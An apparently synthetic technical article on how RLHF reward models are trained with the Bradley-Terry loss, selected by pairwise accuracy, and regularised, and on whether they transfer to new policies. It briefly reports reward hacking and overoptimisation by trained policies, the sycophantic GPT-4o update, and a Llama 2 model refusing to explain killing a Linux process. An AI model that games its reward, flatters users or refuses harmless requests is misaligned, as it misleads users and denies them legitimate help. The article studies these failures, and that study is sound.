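# Training reward models on pairwise accuracy, and whether what they learn transfers

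## How reward models are learned from preferences, and what transfer means

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers build one when they want responses to have a quality they can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as clarity or kindness. They fit the function to people's choices between responses, then train the system to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first applied it mostly to control problems and games, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents on Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the accepted way to turn a language model into an assistant, and ChatGPT followed with nearly the same method.

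### From one preference pair to a trained policy

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook that appeared in print in July 2026, gives an example of a preference pair. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. An annotator marks the warmer response as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up the preference pair.

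The first step of RLHF is to collect many such pairs and fit a reward model to them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts and had annotators rank four to nine responses to each, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Developers then take a language model, usually one that already follows instructions, and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The usual loss comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons and depends only on the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

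Suppose the fitted model gives the warm response 1.8 and the blunt one 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin of 1.2 corresponds to a 77 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the warm response. Pairwise accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. This pair would count as correct even if the margin were 0.01. Developers compute pairwise accuracy on a validation set of pairs held back from training, and keep the version of the reward model with the highest accuracy. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the maximum that developers typically reached at 60 to 75 per cent.

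In the second step, the developer applies the reward model to a policy, the system being trained, which here is the language model that replies to the user. The simplest use is best-of-n. The policy writes, say, sixteen replies to the panicking user, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring replies, the method is called rejection sampling. WebGPT, Llama 2's chat models and Anthropic's early assistant all used it, according to the RLHF Book's chapter on rejection sampling.

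In reinforcement learning, the policy writes replies to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Replies sampled from the policy being trained, rather than from other models or people, are called on-policy. Developers normally also subtract a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from its starting point. A larger penalty coefficient keeps the policy closer to that starting point but limits how much it can change to raise the score.

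After enough of these rounds, the policy may answer the panicking user in ways that no annotator compared. The coverage of the training pairs is how well they represent the outputs a policy may later produce, and it tends to get worse as the policy changes.

### The true reward is an assumption

In theory, a reward model is judged against a true reward function, which annotators' choices are assumed to reflect with some noise. Nobody has observed such a function for replies to anxious users. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the assumptions behind the idea of a true reward: that preferences exist, that all of them can be put on a numerical scale, and that raising the measured number improves behaviour. They prefer to think of reward models as targets for optimisation rather than as accurate pictures of human values.

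A reward model combines helpfulness, tone, length and taste into one number. The classical support for using a single scale is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences obey a few axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), one utility function can represent them. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Annotators' preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the comparison, and can be cyclic when the material is complex.

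Experimenters can get around the difficulty by choosing the true reward themselves. They generate the preference labels from a known function, such as the score in a game, and then check how much of that function the reward model recovered. Knowing the true reward also lets them measure regret, which is the average true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy that training produced. For real annotators, regret is useful as an idea, but nobody can compute it.

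### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is a reward model's continued usefulness beyond the pairs in its training data. The word covers at least four situations.

The mildest form of transfer is to a new prompt. For example, another user cannot sleep before a job interview. The same kinds of models as in training write two replies, and the reward model has to rank them as an annotator would.

A reward model can misjudge responses from a new policy even when the prompt stays the same. Later in training, the policy might answer the panicking user with four paragraphs of reassurance and no advice. In the original pair, the annotator chose the warmer response, which was also longer and more specific, so the choice is compatible with a reward for warmth, length or specific advice. If the reward model has learned to reward sympathetic phrasing, it will score the four paragraphs very highly and still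 rank the original pair correctly.

Training a new policy from scratch is a further test of whether a reward model transfers. In the 2017 Atari work, the reward model and the policy learned together, with new comparisons of the agent's behaviour added as it improved. The reward model only had to guide that one policy from its current behaviour. A second policy that starts from random behaviour also needs sensible scores for its early attempts, and it may take a route that the first never took. Language models seldom start from scratch in RLHF, which fine-tunes a pretrained model, so the nearest equivalent is to train a different language model on a finished reward model.

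Finally, the environment itself may work differently. Ordinary chat training hardly has an environment, because the prompt comes from a dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt. In control tasks, actions affect what happens next, and a learned reward that is right in one environment can be wrong in another where the same actions have different effects. Another of the textbook's examples is a thermostat, whose true reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. A learned reward that gives the point for having the heater on below 70 and off above it might rank behaviours almost the same way as the true reward in a room that warms and cools quickly. In a room with a slow radiator, a policy that maximises the learned reward will overshoot, because the heat keeps coming after the switch is off, whereas the true reward would favour switching off early. Language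 models that operate software face a version of this problem, since the same command can have different effects on different machines.

Ordinary held-out accuracy tests at most the first of these, the new prompt. Developers usually take the validation set from the same collection as the training pairs, so the same models wrote the responses and the same annotators judged them. Sometimes even the prompts aren't new. One ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and if the data is split by pair rather than by prompt, pairs from the same ranking end up in both the training and validation sets.

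Public benchmarks test reward models somewhat more broadly because they include pairs from other sources, but their responses are also fixed in advance. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained once with each, and with one of them it collapsed while its reward kept rising. This single comparison shows that such a collapse can happen despite near-equal accuracy, but not how often it does.

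### Correct ranking and survival under optimisation

The loss rewards correct ranking on pairs that have already been collected. Policy training needs a function whose highest-scoring outputs are good, even after an optimiser has searched hard for high scores. A function can fail at this with little sign of it in the accuracy figure, because it may rank nearly every ordinary pair correctly and still wrongly give its highest scores to a few strange responses, which the optimiser then moves towards. Training metrics may give no warning either. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, recalls the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model validate nearly anything users told it. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, and the company withdrew the update within days.

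The pairwise objective is only one possible cause. Poor coverage in the comparison data, a reward model too small to represent what annotators care about, or overly aggressive policy training could each produce the same symptom, and the remedies differ. For example, collecting more comparisons will not help much if the loss is insensitive to what matters, but if the needed comparisons are missing, changing the loss will not replace them.

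In 2023, Lambert and Calandra named the general problem objective mismatch. They borrowed the term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose actions. Lambert and other colleagues had argued in 2020 that a more accurate predictor can lead the agent to choose worse actions. Lambert and Calandra saw the same mismatch between a reward model's agreement with annotators and the quality of the resulting policy, and extended it to the evaluations that developers run at the end. Developers work on the reward model, the policy and the evaluations separately, and tend to assume that progress on one carries over to the others.

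The position paper illustrates the mismatch more than it measures it. In one example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". This is a real failure of RLHF, but the cause could just as easily be the preference data as the loss function.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside reward models fitted to preferences. When a program can check an answer, they use its result as the reward. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* contrasts a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where the answer 77 earns a reward of 1, with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer to check against. In practice, training runs mix both kinds of reward. The companies that make the leading closed models do not publish their full training recipes, so most details come from developers who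 release their models' weights.

For tasks that no program can check, several of these developers have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that typically reason in writing about a response before grading it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping single-number reward models altogether. Rules and test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy network itself grades responses using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, because the generative ones are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

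NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) makes the usual argument for switching from Bradley-Terry to generative reward models, which is that generative ones generalise better and so reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the score. But the *RLHF Book* says generative reward models score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. Both could be true if the benchmarks don't measure what matters in policy training.

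A grade from another model is still a proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary language-model judges scored higher and higher with the judge used in training but eventually scored lower with a gold-standard judge. Rubrics do not always prevent this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even though the grader was relatively strong.

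Conventional reward models are still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, uses a public Bradley-Terry model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the policy's own responses. This is a routine case of transfer to a new policy, but a higher score did not always mean a better response. The developers also left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response satisfied complex constraints.

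A generative reward model doesn't need a new objective either. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains one on curated preference pairs, with a loss similar to the one used for reward models that output a single number. The model compares each response with a fixed reference, and its confidence that the response wins becomes a Bradley-Terry win rate, which the policy learns to raise. A second model lowers the reward model's training reward when the reward model picks the right response through faulty reasoning. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, adding this second model improved results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark tested.

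## From pairwise accuracy to a loss that can be trained

For one preference pair, write r⁺ for the preferred response's score and r⁻ for the other's. The margin is then m = r⁺ − r⁻, and over N pairs

accuracy = (number of pairs with m > 0) / N.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise accuracy to score reward models on its benchmark, RewardBench. Random scores would get half the pairs right.

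A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, an optimiser calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect some quantity (the list of these effects is the gradient), then adjusts the parameters to improve that quantity. Accuracy has no useful gradient because it changes only when a pair's margin crosses zero, and then it jumps by 1/N. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Suppose the warm reply to the panicking user scores 0.02 below the blunt one, and a slight change in the parameters cuts the gap to 0.01. The pair is still ranked wrongly, so accuracy stays the same. Developers therefore train on a smooth function of the margin and use accuracy to check the result.

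### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first response:

P = exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) = σ(m).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r⁺) gives the second form, and σ, the sigmoid, is the name of that S-shaped function. It equals 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.77 at the margin of 1.2 in the earlier example. If annotators label the pairs independently, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of σ(m) over the pairs. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm:

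loss = average of −log σ(m) = average of log(1 + exp(−m)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert and Calandra print the loss with the two scores swapped, as log(1 + exp(r⁺ − r⁻)). This is a slip, since minimising it would teach a reward model to rank every pair backwards.

For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), and the gradient with respect to the parameters is

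−(1 − σ(m)) × (gradient of r⁺ − gradient of r⁻).

A training step therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, with a weight equal to the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the reverse ranking. That weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.982 at a margin of −4. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect, while a mislabeled pair gets more weight as the model gets better at ranking the others. The weight never reaches zero, so a model that can rank all its training pairs correctly can always lower the loss further by widening the margins. Early stopping or a penalty on the parameters is needed to keep the margins from growing indefinitely.

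Divided by log 2 (about 0.693, using natural logarithms), the loss is never smaller than the error rate. A wrongly ranked pair has a margin of zero or less, so its loss is at least log 2 and it contributes at least 1 after the division. A correctly ranked pair contributes something above 0. Averaging over pairs gives

error rate ≤ loss / log 2.

A loss near zero therefore guarantees accuracy close to 100 per cent, but the bound is almost no use at the accuracies that reward models usually reach on human preferences. For example, a model that gives the preferred response a 75 per cent chance in three out of four pairs, and a 25 per cent chance in the rest, has a loss of 0.562. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 81 per cent, although the actual rate is 25 per cent.

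### When loss and accuracy disagree

Four validation pairs are enough to show that the two measures can favour different models.

| Margins on four pairs | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 0.644 |
| 4, 4, 4, −0.5 | 75% | 0.257 |
| 2, 2, 2, −2 | 75% | 0.627 |
| 4, 4, 4, −4 | 75% | 1.018 |

The model in the top row ranks all four pairs correctly but gives each preferred response only a 52 per cent chance. The model in the second row gets one pair slightly wrong but gives the preferred response a 98 per cent chance in each of the other three. A developer would keep the first model if selecting by accuracy and the second if selecting by loss.

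The bottom two rows show the same model before and after all its scores double. The ranking is identical, so accuracy stays at 75 per cent, but the loss rises by more than half because the margin on the one misranked pair also doubles. Similarly, margins can keep growing during a long training run, so that validation loss climbs while validation accuracy stays flat.

### What the validation set does

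A shorthand description of the whole procedure is that a reward model is trained on regularised accuracy on a validation set. Taken literally, this is impossible, because accuracy supplies no gradient. The shorthand merges two steps:

1. For each choice of settings (learning rate, number of passes through the data, strength of any penalty), the optimiser lowers the Bradley-Terry loss plus the penalty on the training pairs. It saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals.
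2. The developer computes the accuracy of every checkpoint from every run on the validation pairs, and keeps the best.

The validation labels affect the finished model only through the second step. With 20 runs of 10 checkpoints each, the developer picks one of 200 candidates, and specifying that choice takes fewer than 8 bits of information. Everything else the model has learned about preferences comes from the training pairs and the language model it started as.

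*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tuned its reward models on validation loss rather than accuracy. It held out about 37 per cent of the comparisons for each model and adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two passes through the data.

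The best evidence on whether to select checkpoints by loss or by accuracy comes from supervised fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examines 60 finished runs in which language models learned to solve mathematics problems. Checkpoints chosen for the best validation accuracy scored 0.71 percentage points higher on new problems than those chosen for the lowest validation loss. But they did no measurably better than the last checkpoint (a difference of 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35). The loss in these runs is computed word by word and the accuracy on final answers, so the two are less closely related than a reward model's loss and accuracy, and the size of the effect may not carry over. The result suggests that developers shouldn't expect much from careful checkpoint selection within a single run.

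A low validation loss also does not guarantee that a policy can safely optimise against a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared small reward models trained on the same data, with slightly different validation losses. Some models with lower losses were overoptimised in best-of-n sampling, but the one with the highest loss was not.

### How selection wears a validation set out

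With 2,000 validation pairs and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about one percentage point. The validation score is right on average for a model fixed in advance, but once the developer uses it to choose between models, the winner's score tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores, as *BRIDGE* (2026) explains. If 20 candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the highest scorer would, on average, score nearly two points above its true accuracy by luck.

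In practice the errors are far from independent. All the candidates are scored on the same pairs, and checkpoints from one run mostly fail on the same ones, so much of the luck is shared and does not affect which one wins. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias in automated model searches on 58 classification datasets. Picking the winner on the test set inflated its score by 0.11 points with 2 candidates and 0.27 points with 80, although few of the searches reached 80.

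The bias can be much worse if developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. For example, a developer might try five variations on a data mixture that scored well, keep the best and then vary that. Each round fits the final model a little more closely to the quirks of those 2,000 pairs. For k models fixed in advance and n examples, the theoretical error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst case for models chosen adaptively, on a two-way choice, as √(k/n). Ignoring constants, 100 models and 2,000 pairs give an error of about 5 percentage points if the models are fixed in advance, and up to about 22 if they are chosen adaptively.

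That worst case requires someone to combine the scores almost as an attacker would, and ordinary developers don't seem to come close to doing this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants had repeatedly checked their work against the same holdout set, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

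Some developers may have tuned their reward models to a popular benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored many reward models on both the original RewardBench and a new benchmark, and the two scores agreed less well for other developers' models than for those the team had trained itself. Models also scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but this is partly because most of its questions ask for the best of four responses. The simplest protection against such tuning is a separate test set that developers don't use to make any choices.

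### How label noise limits accuracy

Suppose annotators mark the wrong response in a fraction e of pairs, at random. A reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5a. A perfect ranker scores 75 per cent, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 70, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 65. The flipped labels halve the gap between models, so a true gap of two points is measured as one, which is about the standard error on 2,000 pairs. Comparing two models on the same pairs helps somewhat, since only the pairs they rank differently affect the gap. If they differ on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points.

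Errors in real labels are unevenly distributed across pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and averaged their margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average disagreed with labels they had trained on. In one such pair, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and "That's a tough one" was labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54 per cent of those near zero, and 16 per cent of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 is not a neutral judge, but the pattern suggests that many labels at the bottom are wrong and many in the middle are close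 to random.

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for near-random choices between closely matched options, because a true margin near zero gives a probability near one half. But it doesn't account for mistakes on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent however large the margin.

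The rate at which annotators agree with each other is related to the ceiling on accuracy but is not the same thing, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling. If each of two annotators errs at random on a fraction e of pairs, they agree on (1 − e)² + e² of them. An agreement rate of 72.6 per cent then implies that each errs on about 16 per cent, so a perfect ranker would match one annotator's labels 84 per cent of the time. But if the annotators always agree on clear pairs and label the rest at random, a perfect ranker would match only 72.6 per cent. The ceiling lies between these two figures.

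*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and the choices of annotators they had not been trained on with 69.6 per cent accuracy. The 72.4 per cent figure may be as much as 11 points below the highest achievable accuracy, even though it nearly matches the agreement rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63 per cent of the time, and agreement rates reported up to 2023 generally fell between 60 and 75 per cent, as did the best held-out accuracy.

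More recent figures vary with the task but don't show a general improvement:

- In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs. Language models used as annotators agreed with one another on over 90 per cent, though models can agree because they share a bias.
- In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4 per cent of the time over 5,651 pairs. The trained model reached 65.7 per cent, and the paper puts most of the remaining error down to ambiguous pairs. That follows only if the ceiling is close to the agreement rate. With evenly spread errors, it would be about 83 per cent.
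- *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on human choices between chatbot answers. A public one was right on 57 per cent of coding pairs and 71 per cent of mathematics pairs, and a proprietary one on 74 and 88 per cent.
- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), from October, ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by five points.

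The last result matters because hiring more consistent annotators, or modelling how annotators differ, would not remove this kind of noise.

### Overfitting after one epoch

OpenAI found that InstructGPT's reward models tended to overfit after a single epoch (one pass through the training pairs), and even within one if it shuffled all the comparisons together. When an annotator ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over shuffled pairs trains on the same text eight times. OpenAI instead put all the comparisons from one prompt into a single gradient step, which greatly improved both validation accuracy and loss.

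Stopping after one epoch became standard practice, but it is not always necessary. Malik and colleagues list the 18 best reward models for different combinations of base model and data, and eight of them had trained for two epochs. In *A Long Way to Go*, validation accuracy had not fallen significantly even after five epochs. Growing margins may explain part of the disagreement, since they can increase the loss without changing accuracy.

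Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the problem to responses that appear in very few comparisons. Their example has three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling however high the third option's score goes, because that option appears in no other comparison. A policy that maximises the learned reward then picks the third option and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

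This also suggests why stopping early works. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset moves each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The score of an option with a single comparison therefore barely moves, whether it won or lost. But one step may also leave well-tested options far from their true rewards.

Iterative Data Smoothing tries to keep the caution and still train for longer. It replaces each hard label, 1 or 0, with a soft label y, the estimated probability that the first response is better. Every epoch has two parts. The reward model first takes its usual training step using the current labels, and then each label moves towards the model's own estimate:

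new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(m),

where m is now the first response's score minus the second's. In their language-model experiments β was 0.7. If a pair starts with the label 1 and the model gives the first response a 60 per cent chance, the new label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model gives it only 20 per cent, the new label is 0.44, and the pair now counts slightly in favour of the other response. With a soft label, the gradient with respect to the margin is σ(m) − y. The pull therefore stops when the prediction matches the label, instead of driving the margin towards infinity.

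The method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. For options with many comparisons, the scores move quickly and approach the true rewards while the labels are still close to the original data. For options with few, the labels drift to one half before the scores have changed much, so the margin stays near zero. If training ran forever, every label would drift to one half and all rewards would become equal, which is the only resting point in Zhu and colleagues' analysis. The method therefore still needs a stopping rule.

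To test smoothing on language models, Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the true reward. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels, chose checkpoints by validation loss and reported results on a separate test set. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. When they trained a policy on the ordinary reward model, its true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas the true reward of a policy trained on the smoothed version kept rising.

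The models were small, and the artificial labels contained the kind of random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences, as well as random variation, may contribute to both problems. Smoothing is unlikely to help with bias. If annotators consistently choose the longer answer, the reward model will learn to predict that choice, and smoothing with its estimates will barely change the labels.

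## What regularisation adds to the loss

Iterative Data Smoothing stops margins from growing forever by changing the labels. Most regularisers leave the labels alone and add a penalty to the loss instead:

total loss = average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Usually many reward functions rank the training pairs equally well, and the penalty raises the loss more for some of them than for others. Regularisers differ mainly in whether they act on the labels or on the model's weights, scores or internal representations of the responses.

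### How a penalty sets the margin

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, uses a sports example to show why unpenalised margins grow without limit. If player A beats player B five times in a row, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, although five wins are weak evidence that A can never lose. A preference pair often has only one label, so the evidence for an infinite margin is even weaker.

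The squared-score penalty, which statisticians call ridge, adds λ(r⁺² + r⁻²) for each pair. Suppose the two replies to the panicking user are the only training pair, the label is right, and training can set both scores freely. For a given margin d, the penalty is smallest when the scores are d/2 and −d/2, where it comes to λd²/2. The total loss is then log(1 + exp(−d)) + λd²/2, and it is lowest where

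σ(−d) = λd.

The left side is how strongly the Bradley-Terry loss widens the margin, and the right side is how strongly the penalty narrows it. They balance at a margin of about 3.36 when λ is 0.01 and about 1.63 when λ is 0.1. Both models are trained on the same data and reach 100 per cent accuracy, but the larger penalty alone lowers the warm reply's predicted chance of winning the comparison from 97 per cent to 84 per cent.

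### Weights and stopping time

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. To see how this affects margins, write the score as

r = w · h,

where h is the list of numbers that represents the response inside the model (its hidden state) and w holds the output layer's weights. The margin is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), so shrinking w shrinks every margin. But training also changes h. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models from four base models and found that the length of w was still close to its starting value of 1 at the end. In the two models where they tracked the distance between h⁺ and h⁻, it kept growing. Weight decay on the output layer alone would miss most of this growth, so it has to cover the rest of the network too.

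Early stopping adds no term to the loss, but it also limits the margin. In the one-pair example, suppose gradient descent starts from a margin of zero and changes the margin directly. The training time needed to reach a margin m (the number of steps times the learning rate) is then m + exp(m) − 1. This is about 5.7 for a margin of 1.63 and about 31 for 3.36, so stopping at those times gives the same margins as the two penalties. Each further unit of margin takes nearly three times as long as the last, so a small change in stopping time matters much less late in training than early on.

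### Penalties on scores

The squared-score penalty does two jobs, which a little algebra separates:

r⁺² + r⁻² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½(r⁺ − r⁻)².

The second term limits the margin, while the first, (r⁺ + r⁻)², only keeps the two scores from drifting up or down together. Reward centring uses the first term alone. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added it to the loss with a small coefficient η, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if every score for one prompt rises by the same amount. They wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, and a median or minimum is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary offset.

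In the one-pair example, centring has no effect on the margin. The scores d/2 and −d/2 add up to zero whatever d is, so the penalty is always zero and the best margin is still infinite. A developer who wants bounded margins needs another limit as well.

Centring is nevertheless common. The TRL training library has a built-in setting for it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it to train a 4-billion-parameter reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. However, *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for reward models that judge images as well as text, tested weights from 0 to 0.1 for the centring penalty and left it out of the default configuration.

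Penalties that do limit the scale of the scores work as the theory predicts. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which fits graded preferences rather than wins and losses, a penalty stabilised scores that otherwise grew without bound.

### Sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues apply centring to a whole training batch rather than to each pair. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds

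λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues arrived at the penalty by asking how the loss widens margins. A score is the length of w times the length (norm) of h times the cosine of the angle between them. Since w barely changes in length, training must widen margins mostly by moving h⁺ and h⁻ apart or by turning their difference towards w. In their runs, the average distance between h⁺ and h⁻ rose throughout training, and the distances varied more across pairs. The norms of h also covered different ranges for training data and for unseen prompts and responses. Hong and colleagues consider this spread the main cause of poor generalisation. With the penalty, the norms stayed in a much more consistent range.

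To test generalisation they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses that 17 language models had written to 51,200 prompts. Hong and colleagues then tested the trained reward models on fresh responses in four scenarios, which combine seen or new prompts with seen or new response-writing models. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

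| Prompts | Models that wrote the responses | Bradley-Terry | With sum-to-zero penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New | Seen | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Seen | New | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| New | New | 79.4% | 80.5% |

The paper gives the last three rows as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that converts to pairwise accuracy as (1 + τ)/2. New prompts made no difference, but responses from unfamiliar models lowered accuracy by nearly six points. The penalty helped in 15 of 16 comparisons across the four base models, but never by much more than one point, so most of the loss from unfamiliar responses remained.

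Two of the alternative losses they tried are relevant to the diagnosis. One pushes margins wider than Bradley-Terry does, and it was less accurate in every test, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. The other divides each margin by the size of the two scores, so scaling up the scores doesn't lower the loss. It was the least accurate, which suggests that the norm of h carries useful information as well as causing problems.

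The formula doesn't fully explain why the penalty works. If every pair in a batch has scores of d/2 and −d/2, the batch average is zero and so is the penalty, however large d is. The printed penalty also has the same gradient for every response in the batch. The paper argues that the penalty restrains extreme scores because its gradient is proportional to each response's own score, but that is the gradient of a squared-score penalty. If the code follows the printed formula, any narrowing of the norms must come indirectly through the weights that all responses share.

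Hong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public set of 80,000 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. The paper advertises a gain of more than 5 per cent, which is on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent at the strongest setting, λ = 0.01. On easy pairs it fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. The unregularised model was another team's released checkpoint, so other training differences could have contributed, but hard-pair accuracy also rose steadily with λ among the models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. They cite the benchmark's developers, who found that hard-pair accuracy best predicts how well a policy turns out and that easy-pair accuracy hardly predicts it. If so, the regularised model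 should be better for training a policy, even though its overall accuracy is about the same.

### Smoothed labels and margin terms

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε, as if annotators chose the other response a fraction ε of the time. The loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm.

The right-hand side follows because log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that smoothing is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. For a single clean pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε is 0.1 and 4.60 when it is 0.01. Glickman gets the same effect in sport by adding invented games that give each player the same fractional number of wins. Adding 1/98 of a win to each side of a single real result gives the winner a 99 per cent chance of winning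 the next game, the same as smoothing with ε = 0.01.

GRAM is a generative reward model. It takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter A or B. Here m is the difference between its raw outputs for the two letters. The model first learns to write both responses from the prompt, which needs no preference labels, and then learns from smoothed labels to predict which response is preferred.

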